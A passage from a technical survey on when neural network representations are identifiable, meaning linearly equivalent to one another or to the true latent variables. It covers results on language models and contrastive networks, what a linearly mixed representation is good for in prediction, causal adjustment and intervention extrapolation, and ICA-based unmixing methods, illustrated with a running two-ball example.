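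### Early experiments

The theorem assumes that two networks make identical predictions, but networks trained imperfectly on finite data never quite do. Roeder and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis to measure how close trained networks come to linear equivalence. This method finds pairs of linear combinations, one from each representation's coordinates, that correlate as strongly as possible. If the representations are linearly equivalent, the average correlation is 1.

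The first experiment was a simulation built to satisfy the assumptions. The data were points in a plane, divided into 18 classes by their angle, and both networks had two-dimensional representations. A third network of the same architecture supplied the labels, so a perfect fit was possible. After about 4,000 training steps, the average correlation had reached its maximum, and the two representations were almost exactly linearly related.

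Roeder and colleagues then trained pairs of contrastive networks with 64-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The correlation between paired networks rose during training, and it was higher with more training data and with larger hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units.

Their last experiment compared four published versions of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last hidden layers of the four models correlated with one another much more strongly than three earlier layers did. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer. But the models differ in size and therefore in how well they predict, whereas the theorem requires equal predictions and representations of equal length. The comparison also kept only the leading principal components of each representation, the directions in which it varies most.

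### What equivalent language models share

Marconato and colleagues extended the theorem to models with representations of different lengths and to models that fail the diversity condition. They split each representation into a part that affects the predictions and a part that doesn't. Two models with the same vocabulary give the same next-token probabilities if and only if the parts that affect the predictions are related by invertible linear maps, matched to preserve the scores. Those parts must have the same dimension in both models, but the rest can differ in any way.

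This result helps to explain why researchers keep finding the same linear patterns in different language models. A linear classifier can often tell from a model's representation of a text whether the text is in English, for example. Marconato and colleagues trace such patterns to what happens when a question follows the text. Let s be a text, and let sq be the same text followed by "Is the text written in English?" Suppose that in one model

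f₁(sq) = A f₁(s) + a

for every text s, with a fixed matrix A and vector a. A linear classifier applied to f₁(s) can then reproduce the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would give after the question. If a second model has f₂ = Lf₁, substituting gives

f₂(sq) = LAL⁻¹ f₂(s) + La,

which has the same form. So either all models with these next-token probabilities have the property or none do. Without the diversity condition, the conclusion still holds for the parts of the representation that affect the predictions.

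Equivalent models are less certain to share parallel directions. In many models, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Equivalent models must share this pattern only within the part of the representation that affects predictions, yet plots of whole representations often show it too. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may hold in these models, or that training favours some of the equivalent solutions over others.

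The argument holds only if the models assign exactly the same probabilities, and Marconato and colleagues doubt that real models can all match the true distribution of text. The exponential gives every sequence a positive probability, but some sequences never occur in real text.

### Nearly equal predictions

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models can make nearly equal predictions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, without having nearly linearly equivalent representations. KL divergence is the usual measure of closeness, and training by maximum likelihood amounts to minimising it from the true distribution.

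The KL divergence weights each label by its probability, so improbable labels barely affect it. Suppose one network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.999 for "automobile", 0.0009 for "ship" and 0.0001 for "horse", and another network swaps the last two. The divergence is only about 0.002, but the logarithm of the ratio of the "ship" probability to the "horse" probability changes from 2.2 to −2.2, and the proof of linear equivalence relies on such ratios.

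Nielsen and colleagues turned this into a general construction with two networks. In the first, all label weights have the same length ρ but point in different directions, and the representation of each input lies closest to the direction of its own label. The second is a copy in which the labels have swapped directions and the clusters of inputs have moved with them. As ρ grows, the probability that both networks assign to each input's own label approaches 1, while their representations stay as different as before.

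| Length ρ of the label weights | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Two networks trained on data with one label per input can therefore both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have representations that are far from linearly equivalent.

It is less clear whether training produces such pairs in practice. Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained a classifier with a two-dimensional representation on CIFAR-10. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their representations had a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so their predictions were not nearly equal. The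 experiment shows that equally good networks can have different representations, which is weaker than the theorem. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten classes, so the rearrangement might not occur in a larger representation.

A stricter measure of closeness does give a guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance from the variation in the two models' log probabilities, without weighting labels by how likely they are. Under some technical conditions, if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of coordinates in the representation. Dissimilarity ranges from 0 to 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for a two-dimensional representation. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 networks was about 1.55. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 coordinates, the distance would have to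 be below 0.0007.

In simulations with two-dimensional representations, widening the hidden layers from 16 to 256 units reduced this distance between networks and made their representations more similar. Roeder and colleagues had seen the same trend with network size. Large networks may therefore agree more than the theory can guarantee, though nobody has yet proved why.

### Agreement between models and agreement with the truth

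Networks can learn representations that are linearly equivalent to each other but not to the true variables. Suppose the labels of the two-ball pictures depend on the cube of ball 1's position, with scores 0, z₁³ and z₂. Every network with a two-dimensional representation that predicts these labels perfectly has a representation linearly equivalent to (z₁³, z₂), so any two such networks are linearly equivalent to each other. But the second step cannot recover z₁ from these representations, because it can only apply a matrix, and z₁ is not a linear combination of z₁³ and z₂.

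The theorem applies to the true variables z only if they fit the model form, meaning that the true label probabilities are proportional to exp(z·w*(y)) for some label weights w*(y). The true variables can then serve as the representation of one of the two networks in the proof, so the representation of any network that predicts perfectly must be linearly equivalent to them. This conclusion also requires enough different labels and a representation with as many coordinates as there are variables.

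There is usually no independent reason to expect this for classes that people chose or for the next word of a text. Some methods, such as time-contrastive learning and identifiable variational autoencoders, derive a link to the truth from assumptions about the distribution of the hidden variables. Another option is to make assumptions about the prediction tasks.

### Learning from many regression tasks

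Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, consider a learner with many prediction tasks on the same kind of observation. In task t, the label depends on the observation only through W_t z, where W_t is an unknown matrix of weights. In the simplest case the label is a weighted sum of the true variables plus Gaussian noise. The learner trains one encoder for all tasks and a separate linear predictor Ŵ_t for each. Three assumptions are enough for linear equivalence:

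- Two different values of W_t z never give the same distribution of labels. Gaussian labels with a fixed variance satisfy this, since W_t z is their mean.
- The true variables vary enough that some d observations have linearly independent vectors z.
- The tasks vary enough that some d rows of their weight matrices are linearly independent.

If the learned model matches the label distribution for every observation in almost every task, then ẑ = Lz for one invertible matrix L. The proof resembles that of Roeder and colleagues, with the true model in place of one of the networks:

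1. By the first assumption, matching the distributions means that W_t z = Ŵ_t ẑ in each task.
2. By the third assumption, d of these equations have linearly independent weights on the left. Stacking them gives Uz = Ûẑ with an invertible matrix U, and so z = U⁻¹Ûẑ.
3. By the second assumption, z takes d linearly independent values. This would be impossible if U⁻¹Û were not invertible, so ẑ = Lz with L = Û⁻¹U.

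For the two balls, suppose one task is to predict the sum z₁ + z₂ and another is to predict the gap z₂ − z₁. A learner with the mixed representation ẑ = (2z₁ + z₂, z₁ + z₂) can solve the first task with ẑ₂ and the second with −2ẑ₁ + 3ẑ₂. Here U has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and Û has rows (0, 1) and (−2, 3). The product Û⁻¹U is the mixing matrix, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). With only the first task, the learner would need to represent only the sum.

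The theorem allows the variables to depend on one another in any way, and z does not have to determine the whole observation. A picture can contain details that affect no label, such as the colour of the background, and the encoder can ignore them. The theorem does assume that every label depends on the true variables through a linear combination. If all the tasks used z₁³ in place of z₁, the learner would recover z₁³.

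Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-drawn images, with labels they generated as weighted sums of the true variables plus noise. The learned representations were linearly equivalent to the true variables, even when those variables were correlated. The exception was when a penalty on the predictors' weights was very large. This penalty is there for the second step, which also assumes that each task needs only some of the variables. Because the labels were linear by construction, the experiment shows that training can find the solution, but it doesn't test whether real tasks have this form.

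### Does next-token prediction recover concepts?

Language models learn from text without any such designed tasks. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) ask whether the models' representations still correspond to concepts that people would recognise, such as topic or sentiment. They assume that hidden concepts c, each with finitely many values, generate both the text so far, x, and the next token, y. The concepts can be causally related to one another in any way, and x and y are independent given c.

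The result concerns the probabilities of the concepts given the text. For any combination c of concept values, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x) = p(y | c) p(c | x) / p(c | x, y).

Liu and colleagues take logarithms and average over c, weighting each combination by p(c | y). They then subtract the same equation for a reference token. If the model predicts perfectly, the left side becomes an inner product of f(x) with a difference of token weights, as in step 2 of the earlier proof. Stacking M tokens and inverting, which again requires the diversity condition, gives

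f(x) = A q(x) + b − error.

Here q(x) is the list of log probabilities log p(c | x), with one entry for each combination of concept values. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for all texts. The error comes from the term p(c | x, y), and three further conditions make it small:

- The text and the next token together almost determine the concepts.
- The probabilities p(c | y) differ very little between the tokens used in the proof.
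- Once the text is known, changing the token hardly changes the log probabilities of the concepts.

The second condition is awkward because A is built from the same differences between tokens. Making these differences small shrinks both the error and the term that carries the concepts, and the theorem does not show that the error is smaller than that term.

Even without any error, the result is weaker than linear equivalence, because the representation is a linear function of log probabilities, not of the concepts' values. With ten yes-or-no concepts, the list q(x) has 1,024 entries, one for each combination. That is more than the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2, so A has no inverse in that case. Liu and colleagues do not prove that A has an inverse in smaller cases.

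In simulations with binary concepts, Liu and colleagues trained a model to predict hidden parts of the data and then tested whether a linear classifier could read the concepts from its representation. Accuracy rose with the number of observed variables, as one would expect if additional variables help identify the concepts. The classifier also remained accurate across causal graphs of different density.

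The true concepts are unknown for real language models, so Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem. If two texts differ in a single binary concept, the difference between their representations should point in a direction specific to that concept, and a linear classifier for the concept should line up with that direction and no other. They tested models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 families, using counterfactual word pairs for 27 concepts. The matrix of inner products between the 27 directions and the classifiers was close to the identity, as predicted.

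This supports the theory only modestly. Liu and colleagues trained each classifier on the same pairs that defined its direction, so the two were likely to align anyway. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions are also usually close to perpendicular, so the other values in the table would be small even if the theory were wrong. Liu and colleagues leave the second step, extracting the probabilities of individual concepts from the linear mixture, to future work.

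## What a linearly mixed representation is good for

A linear mixture loses no information, and a single matrix, L⁻¹, could undo it. Some uses don't require finding that matrix, because a model trained on the representation can incorporate L⁻¹ into its weights. Other uses depend on what each coordinate contains, so they need the second step. A representation can therefore be good enough for one use but not another, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) argues that identifiability must always be stated for a particular use.

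| Use | Is a linear mixture enough? |
|---|---|
| Predicting a label with an unpenalised linear model | Yes |
| Predicting a label from few examples when few variables matter | Unmixed variables do better |
| Adjusting for a common cause | Yes, with a suitable regression method |
| Predicting the result of a new action | Yes, if actions shift the variables linearly |
| Changing one variable, naming it, or reading off a causal graph | No |

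### Linear prediction

Suppose a linear model predicts a label from the true variables z as Wz. On the mixed representation ẑ = Lz, the weights WL⁻¹ give the same output, because WL⁻¹Lz = Wz. Every linear predictor on z therefore has an equivalent on ẑ, and vice versa, so the best fits on the two make the same predictions. Lachapelle and colleagues prove this for maximum likelihood, which includes least-squares regression and ordinary classification.

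The result holds for a training set of any size, provided that the best fit is unique. Suppose the label is the position of ball 1 plus noise, and fitting a small sample gives slightly wrong weights of (0.9, 0.1) on the true positions. Fitting the same sample on ẑ gives weights of (0.8, −0.7). With the balls at 1 and 3, ẑ is (5, 4) and both models predict 1.2, so unmixing the variables would not have corrected the error.

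### Prediction when few variables matter

With little data, a common way to avoid overfitting is to force the predictor to use only a few coordinates. This works well if the label depends on few variables and each has its own coordinate. Lachapelle and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the best weights on ẑ are WL⁻¹. These weights use as many coordinates as W if L only reorders and rescales the variables, but may use more otherwise.

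In the example, the ideal weights for predicting ball 1's position are (1, 0) on the true variables and (1, −1) on the mixture. A predictor limited to one coordinate is therefore exact on the true variables. On the mixture, the best single coordinate is ẑ₁, which leaves 10 per cent of the variance of z₁ unexplained however much data there is. Limiting the number of coordinates reduces overfitting for both representations, but on the mixture it also rules out the exact predictor.

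The advantage of unmixing depends on the task. If the label were z₁ + z₂, a predictor would need both true variables but only ẑ₂ from the mixed representation. The argument for unmixing assumes that typical tasks depend on only a few of the true variables. If many tasks do, a learner can use their sparsity to find the unmixing matrix.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the argument in a simulation with 100 correlated Gaussian variables. The label was a weighted sum of some of these variables plus noise. They mixed the variables by multiplying them by a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects them. They then compared Lasso regression, which penalises the absolute sizes of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, with Ridge regression, which penalises their squares and rarely sets any to zero.

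When only 5 per cent of the variables mattered, Lasso on the true variables explained more than half of the variance in the labels with 25 training examples. Lasso on the mixture and Ridge on either representation explained almost none. Lasso reached its best performance with 50 examples on the true variables and 150 on the mixture. This advantage of the true variables shrank as the share of variables that mattered rose to 80 per cent. Ridge performed identically on both representations because the mixing matrix was orthogonal, which leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. Ridge's results would differ between the two if the matrix stretched some directions.

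Earlier experiments on images disagreed about whether separating the variables saves data. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019) trained 3,600 reasoning models on representations from 360 other models, and found that the reasoning models needed fewer examples when the variables were better separated. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) found no reliable saving. In the simulation, separation helped only when the task and the predictor were both sparse and there were few examples, which might explain the disagreement. But the representations in the image experiments could differ by more than a linear mixing, so neither study measures the value of the second step alone.

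### Adjusting for a common cause

Doctors may treat severely ill patients more often, and these patients may recover less often. A simple comparison of treated and untreated patients would then make the treatment look worse than it is. If a scan shows how severe the illness is, an analyst can correct for this by including a representation of the scan in the analysis. The representation's individual coordinates do not need to mean anything, because the analyst only has to hold their combined information fixed.

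The choice of regression method still matters. Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025) prove in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* that almost every invertible matrix destroys sparsity and additivity, two properties that many methods rely on. Additivity means that the outcome is a sum of separate functions of each coordinate. For example, z₁² is additive, but in the mixed coordinates it becomes (ẑ₁ − ẑ₂)², which contains the product ẑ₁ẑ₂. Any invertible matrix preserves smoothness and the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is the number of directions in which they really vary.

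Schulte and colleagues represented each film review as 768 numbers from BERT. They simulated a treatment and an outcome that both depended on whether the review was positive, then estimated the treatment's effect with double machine learning, a method that models both the outcome and the chance of treatment. The estimates were unbiased with ordinary linear regression but strongly biased with random forests, which split the data on one coordinate at a time, and with Lasso. The same pattern appeared with chest X-rays.

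This fits the theory, but nobody can check whether Lasso would have succeeded on unmixed coordinates, because nobody has an unmixed version of BERT's. Linear regression was not enough by itself, since a simpler method that modelled only the outcome was biased with all three kinds of regression.

### Predicting the effect of a new action

A linear mixture can also be enough to predict the effects of interventions that never occurred in the training data. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, consider an action a, such as the dose of a drug, that shifts the hidden variables:

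z = Ma + v
y = r(z) + e

M is an unknown matrix, y is the outcome, r is an unknown and possibly nonlinear function, and v and e are noise. The action is independent of the noise, but v and e may depend on each other, so an unobserved factor may affect both the hidden variables and the outcome. The learner sees a, y and an observation x = g(z), and has to predict the average outcome for an action outside the range it has seen.

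Regressing y on a does not solve the problem. Saengkyongam and colleagues construct two models that have the same average outcome for every action between 0 and 1, but different averages for actions between −3 and −2. The observation x supplies what is missing. Given a representation ẑ = Lz, they proceed as follows:

1. Regress ẑ on a. The fitted matrix is LM, and the residuals are Lv.
2. Regress y on ẑ and the residuals together, as the sum of a function of ẑ and a function of the residuals. The first function is r(L⁻¹ẑ), up to a constant. The second absorbs the part of e that depends on v.
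3. For a new action a*, add LMa* to each residual, apply the function of ẑ, and average the results. Set the constant so that the average prediction on the training data matches the average outcome.

L drops out because the function in step 2 undoes it. Suppose one action pushes ball 1 and another pushes ball 2, so that z₁ = a₁ + u₁ and z₂ = z₁ + a₂ + u₂, and the outcome is z₁² plus noise. Step 1 finds

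ẑ₁ = 3a₁ + a₂ + residual
ẑ₂ = 2a₁ + a₂ + residual

and step 2 finds the function (ẑ₁ − ẑ₂)². For the new action a₁ = 3, a₂ = 0, the difference ẑ₁ − ẑ₂ is 3 + u₁, and its square averages 10. This is the correct answer, and the learner obtained it without knowing the position of either ball.

The method works because an unseen action need not produce unseen values of z. Saengkyongam and colleagues assume that the noise v can take any value, so in unlimited training data z does too, and the learner can find r everywhere. A new action only changes how often each value of z occurs. For balls confined to a box, the noise is limited, and the method is not guaranteed to work for an action that pushes them beyond the positions in the training data.

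Other assumptions are that M has full row rank, which requires at least as many action variables as hidden variables, and that different values of z give different observations. The shift Ma must also be linear in the action, or in some known function of it.

For this use, a linear mixture of all the variables is better than a separate but nonlinearly distorted version of each. Suppose z = a + v, where a is the action and v is a standard Gaussian, and the representation is ẑ = z³. The average of ẑ for a given action is a³ + 3a, so a straight line fitted in step 1 would be wrong for large actions.

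Saengkyongam and colleagues use the same fact to carry out the first step. They train an autoencoder with a penalty that makes the average of ẑ a linear function of the action. Under some regularity conditions, an encoder that satisfies this constraint and loses no information recovers the hidden variables up to an affine transformation. In simulations with two or four hidden variables, R² approached 1 as the actions became stronger, and was much lower for ordinary autoencoders.

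They then trained on actions between −1 and 1 in each coordinate and tested on actions between −3 and −1. With 2, 4 and 10 hidden variables, the errors were about as small as when the method was given the true variables, and far smaller than those of a neural network that predicted y from a. These simulations were built to satisfy the linear-shift assumption. In a separate test with one hidden variable, predictions improved as the range of training actions widened, so some noise in every direction is not enough for accurate predictions when data are limited.

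*Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for combinations of interventions, such as altering two genes at once. It assumes that each intervention shifts Gaussian hidden variables by a fixed amount and that the shifts add up. With enough different interventions, the variables are identifiable up to an orthogonal matrix, which is enough to predict the whole distribution of observations for a new combination. Even with a perfect representation, the effect of altering a gene for the first time can't be predicted without other knowledge about that gene.

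On data from about 88,600 leukaemia cells, the method predicted the effects of unseen gene pairs better than earlier deep learning methods, but only about as well as a linear regression on the measured gene activity. Noise in the data may explain why it did no better than the regression, since in simulations the learned representation helped most when the noise was low.

### Changing a single variable

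In the previous examples, the learner could observe how the whole representation responded to an action. Changing one hidden variable directly is harder, because changing one coordinate of the representation can change several hidden variables. In the running example, raising ẑ₁ alone by one moves the balls one unit each in opposite directions. Raising ẑ₂ alone by one moves ball 1 one unit to the left and ball 2 two units to the right.

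Moving ball 2 alone by one unit requires raising both coordinates by one. Moving ball 1 alone by one unit requires raising ẑ₁ by two and ẑ₂ by one. These combinations are the columns of L, which the first step does not determine. For the same reason, linear equivalence is provably not enough to steer a language model one concept at a time.

The block-level identifiability that Li and colleagues describe can be enough, even without complete separation. If a representation separated the two balls but mixed each ball's horizontal and vertical positions, one could still move ball 1 without disturbing ball 2.

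Saengkyongam and colleagues doubt that direct interventions on hidden variables are well defined, and treat actions as the means of changing these variables. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, examine what it means for an action to change only one variable. In their example, two quantities A and B have the same means, variances and covariance as the positions of the two balls. Sofia believes that A causes B and asks Omar to set B to 5. When he does, A becomes fixed at 1. Sofia objects that he has also intervened on A, and accepts the experiment only when A keeps its original distribution, as her model predicted.

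Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, by this standard, every causal model that fits the undisturbed data passes every test. Moving ball 2 changes both ẑ₁ and ẑ₂, so someone defending a wrong causal model of these coordinates could always dismiss the experiment as an intervention on two variables. A causal model is testable only if somebody specifies which actions count as interventions on which variables without relying on the model's own predictions.

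### Reading off a causal graph

Linear mixing can create or remove apparent causal links. If the two balls were independent, each with variance one, ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ would still have a correlation of 0.95, and a graph over them would need an arrow even though the balls have no causal link. Conversely, the mixture (z₁, z₂ − z₁) removes a real link, because its coordinates are the independent noise terms.

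Finding the causal graph requires unmixing the variables, but unmixing may not be enough. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) shows that many methods find the variables by looking for something that stays the same across datasets, which may have nothing to do with causation. Finding the graph often requires explicitly causal assumptions, such as that some of the datasets come from interventions.

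### Naming a variable

People often name a coordinate by looking at the observations in which its value is high. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against this inference for features extracted from language models, since a feature can be interpretable without being unique or identifiable. In the running example, the same inference would make "position of ball 1" seem a good name for ẑ₁, which has a correlation of 0.95 with that position.

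A wrong name for a coordinate may go unnoticed until the causal relations change. If an experimenter places ball 2 at random, independently of ball 1 but with the same variance as before, the correlation between ẑ₁ and ball 1's position falls from 0.95 to 0.82. If ẑ₁ contained only ball 1's position, the correlation would stay at 1.

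## Undoing the mixing with statistical independence or independent ranges

A learner that has recovered a linear mixture ẑ = Lz must still find an unmixing matrix B, which the covariances of ẑ do not determine. If the true variables are independent and not Gaussian, the rest of their distribution provides the missing information. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this information, and several nonlinear methods use ICA as their last step or build on the same idea.

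Causal variables are usually dependent, however, and ICA then returns the wrong variables. In some cases, a weaker condition on the variables' ranges can replace independence.

### Linear independent component analysis

Suppose for now that the two balls do not influence each other. Their positions z₁ and z₂ are independent and uniformly distributed, with mean zero and variance one. The learner has ẑ₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and ẑ₂ = z₁ + z₂. ICA typically proceeds in two stages:

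1. Whiten the data, which means multiplying ẑ by a matrix that makes the coordinates uncorrelated with variance one. The result equals Qz, where Q is an orthogonal matrix, because both z and the whitened data have the identity matrix as their covariance.
2. Rotate the whitened data until the coordinates are as far from Gaussian as possible.

Whitening settles d(d + 1)/2 of the d² unknown numbers. With two variables, one angle remains unknown, and with four variables, six angles.

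Stage 2 works because a sum of independent variables is closer to a Gaussian than its least Gaussian part. One measure of the difference is excess kurtosis, which compares a distribution's tails with a Gaussian's. It is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform variable. The combination cos θ · z₁ + sin θ · z₂ has an excess kurtosis of −1.2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is −1.2 at 0 degrees and −0.6 at 45 degrees. The coordinate is therefore least Gaussian when it depends on only one ball.

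The same rotation makes the coordinates independent. Their mutual information is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy, and it is zero only when they are independent. Rotation doesn't change the joint entropy, so minimising mutual information means minimising the sum of the separate entropies. Among distributions with variance one, the Gaussian has the highest entropy.

Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*, give a short proof that the result is unique up to order and scale. The proof uses Darmois's theorem that if two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. Suppose the coordinates of Bẑ are independent, and let C = BL, so that Bẑ = Cz.

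1. If a column of C had two non-zero entries, one true variable would appear in two independent sums. It would have to be Gaussian, which contradicts the assumption.
2. C is invertible, so no column is entirely zero. Every column therefore has exactly one non-zero entry.
3. Two columns cannot have their non-zero entries in the same row, because they would then be multiples of each other. C therefore only reorders and rescales the variables.

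One Gaussian variable among the others does no harm, but two cannot be separated, because independent standard Gaussians look the same after any rotation.

ICA can need a lot of data even when the variables are non-Gaussian. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) studied FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, on a simple model with one non-Gaussian direction among d. They proved that the number of samples it needs grows at least as fast as d⁴, so doubling d requires about 16 times as much data. Stochastic gradient descent on a smoothed objective can reduce the growth to d², which is optimal.

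### Time-contrastive learning

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, extended ICA to nonlinear mixing functions by training a predictor first:

1. Cut a time series into segments.
2. Train a network to predict which segment an observation comes from. The last hidden layer is the representation ẑ.
3. Apply linear ICA to ẑ.

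The method assumes that the hidden variables are independent and that their distributions change from segment to segment. In the simplest case, the log density of zᵢ in segment τ is λᵢ(τ)q(zᵢ) plus a constant, where q is a fixed function. For a Gaussian with mean zero and a changing variance, q(z) is −z²/2 and λᵢ(τ) is one divided by the variance.

A perfect classifier's scores reveal how much likelier each observation is in segment τ than in segment 1. The mixing function changes both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Taking logarithms gives

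w(τ)·ẑ + constant = Σᵢ (λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)) q(zᵢ),

where w(τ) holds the classifier's weights for segment τ. Stacking these equations for all segments and inverting shows that the values q(z₁), …, q(z_d) are an affine function of ẑ. The segments must differ enough for this, in that no variable's changes in λ are a linear combination of the other variables' changes. ICA can then separate the values q(zᵢ) if they are independent. They cannot be Gaussian, because q has an upper limit.

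Segments that are sufficient for the first step may not be sufficient for the second. Suppose a film shows the two balls jittering independently around the centre, with Gaussian positions. In four equally long segments, their variances are (1, 1), (4, 1), (1, 4) and (4, 4). The first three segments are enough for the network to learn a linear mixture of z₁² and z₂². But over those three segments, the balls never both have large variance, so the squares have a correlation of −0.07 and ICA's assumption of independence fails. Over all four segments, the squares are independent. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) point out in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* that independence under each condition does not imply independence overall.

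The square of the ball's position does not show which side of the centre the ball is on. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that a learner can also recover the sign by finding the surface of observations where the square is zero and giving the two sides opposite signs. They expect this to be very difficult in practice.

In simulations with 20 hidden variables, time-contrastive learning followed by ICA recovered q(zᵢ) reasonably well, while a denoising autoencoder and two earlier ICA methods failed once the mixing was nonlinear. Accuracy rose with the number of segments and fell with the number of layers in the mixing network.

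Hyvärinen and Morioka also applied the method to magnetic recordings of brain activity from nine volunteers. They trained the network on recordings made at rest, then used its features to classify whether a volunteer was hearing, seeing or feeling a stimulus, or resting. The features gave higher accuracy than those of the other methods, which supports their usefulness but does not test the unmixing. As they note, ICA only adds a rotation after whitening, so whitening alone would have given the same accuracy.

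### Identifiable variational autoencoders

The segment number in time-contrastive learning is an example of an auxiliary variable. Hyvärinen and colleagues allow any observed variable u, such as a class label or the recent past, provided that the hidden variables are independent given u. Their network learns to distinguish real pairs of x and u from pairs in which u has been shuffled. If u changes the hidden variables' distributions richly enough, the network recovers each variable separately, up to an invertible distortion, so ICA is unnecessary. A linear mixture remains in simpler cases, including the one-function model above.

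Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, build the auxiliary variable u into a variational autoencoder. The distribution of each hidden variable given u depends on k statistics. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change, k is 2 and the statistics are zᵢ and zᵢ². If the learned model matches the distribution of observations for every value of u, and u has at least dk + 1 sufficiently different values, then the learned statistics are an affine function of the true ones. The mixing function must also be one-to-one, but can otherwise be almost arbitrary.

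This case doesn't need a separate ICA step either, because the form of the model can rule out the remaining mixing. In the Gaussian example with two variables, both ẑ₁ and ẑ₁² must be weighted sums of z₁, z₁², z₂, z₂² and a constant. If ẑ₁ contained a square, ẑ₁² would contain a fourth power, and if ẑ₁ contained both variables, ẑ₁² would contain the product z₁z₂. Neither term is allowed in these sums, so ẑ₁ depends on only one variable.

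The argument fails if u changes only the means of the Gaussians. The only statistic is then zᵢ itself, so no condition on ẑ₁² applies. Rotating independent Gaussians with equal variances changes their means but preserves their independence and variances, so the rotated variables fit the data equally well.

In simulations with five hidden variables and 40 segments, the identifiable autoencoder reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants did much worse. Khemakhem and colleagues also constructed data in which one observed variable was enough to distinguish the segments. Time-contrastive learning classified these segments accurately without recovering the hidden variables, but the identifiable autoencoder recovered them because it had to model the whole distribution of observations.

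### ICA on the features of a supervised network

Human labels can replace time segments. Ahuja and colleagues assume d regression tasks like those of Lachapelle and colleagues, with labels that are weighted sums of the d true variables plus noise. If the tasks are linearly independent, they again recover the variables up to a linear mixture. ICA can then separate the variables if they are independent and non-Gaussian. For class labels, *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) gives conditions under which an ordinary classifier's representation is also linearly related to the true variables.

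Ahuja and colleagues tested the method on 16, 24 and 50 hidden variables, each an independent coin flip. With numerical labels, ICA gave a much higher MCC than the raw features or their principal components. This held even with half as many tasks as variables, which the theorem for this two-step method does not cover. All three representations predicted the labels about equally well.

With yes-or-no labels, the gains were smaller, and with 50 variables there were none. Ahuja and colleagues attribute this to the network, which did not learn the best possible predictor. If so, the problem lies in the first step, not in ICA.

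### Why ICA fails on causal variables

Now restore the causal link between the balls, so that z₂ = z₁ + u₂, and suppose that the noise terms are not Gaussian. In terms of the noise, the mixed representation is ẑ₁ = 3u₁ + u₂ and ẑ₂ = 2u₁ + u₂. ICA therefore recovers the independent noise terms, up to order and scale:

ẑ₁ − ẑ₂ = u₁ = z₁
−2ẑ₁ + 3ẑ₂ = u₂ = z₂ − z₁.

When the balls are at 1 and 3, ICA returns 1 (the position of ball 1) and 2 (the gap between the balls). ICA's MCC is 0.85, lower than the mixed representation's 0.95.

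The same happens in every linear causal model. The true variables are z = Mu, where the invertible matrix M describes the causal links, and the representation is ẑ = LMu. ICA inverts the product LM but cannot separate its factors. In the example, ball 2 could equally well influence ball 1, with z₂ = u₂ and z₁ = z₂ + u₁. If L then had rows (3, −2) and (2, −1), ẑ would be the same function of the noise terms, so no method could distinguish the two explanations using only the distribution of ẑ. Data from several environments can help, because an intervention changes M but not L.

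When the causal variables have already been measured, researchers can use the noise terms to find the direction of a causal link, as Khemakhem and colleagues show with brain scans. If x₁ causes x₂, then x₁ is independent of the noise in x₂, while x₂ depends on both noise terms. Testing for this pattern requires measurements of x₁ and x₂, which are not available when the variables are hidden.

### Independent ranges

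Two variables can be dependent even when every combination of their values is possible. Suppose both balls have positions between −1 and 1, and ball 2 usually lands near ball 1 but can land anywhere in that range. The pairs (z₁, z₂) then fill the square, though unevenly. Because every combination is possible, the two variables have independent ranges, or "independent support" in the literature.

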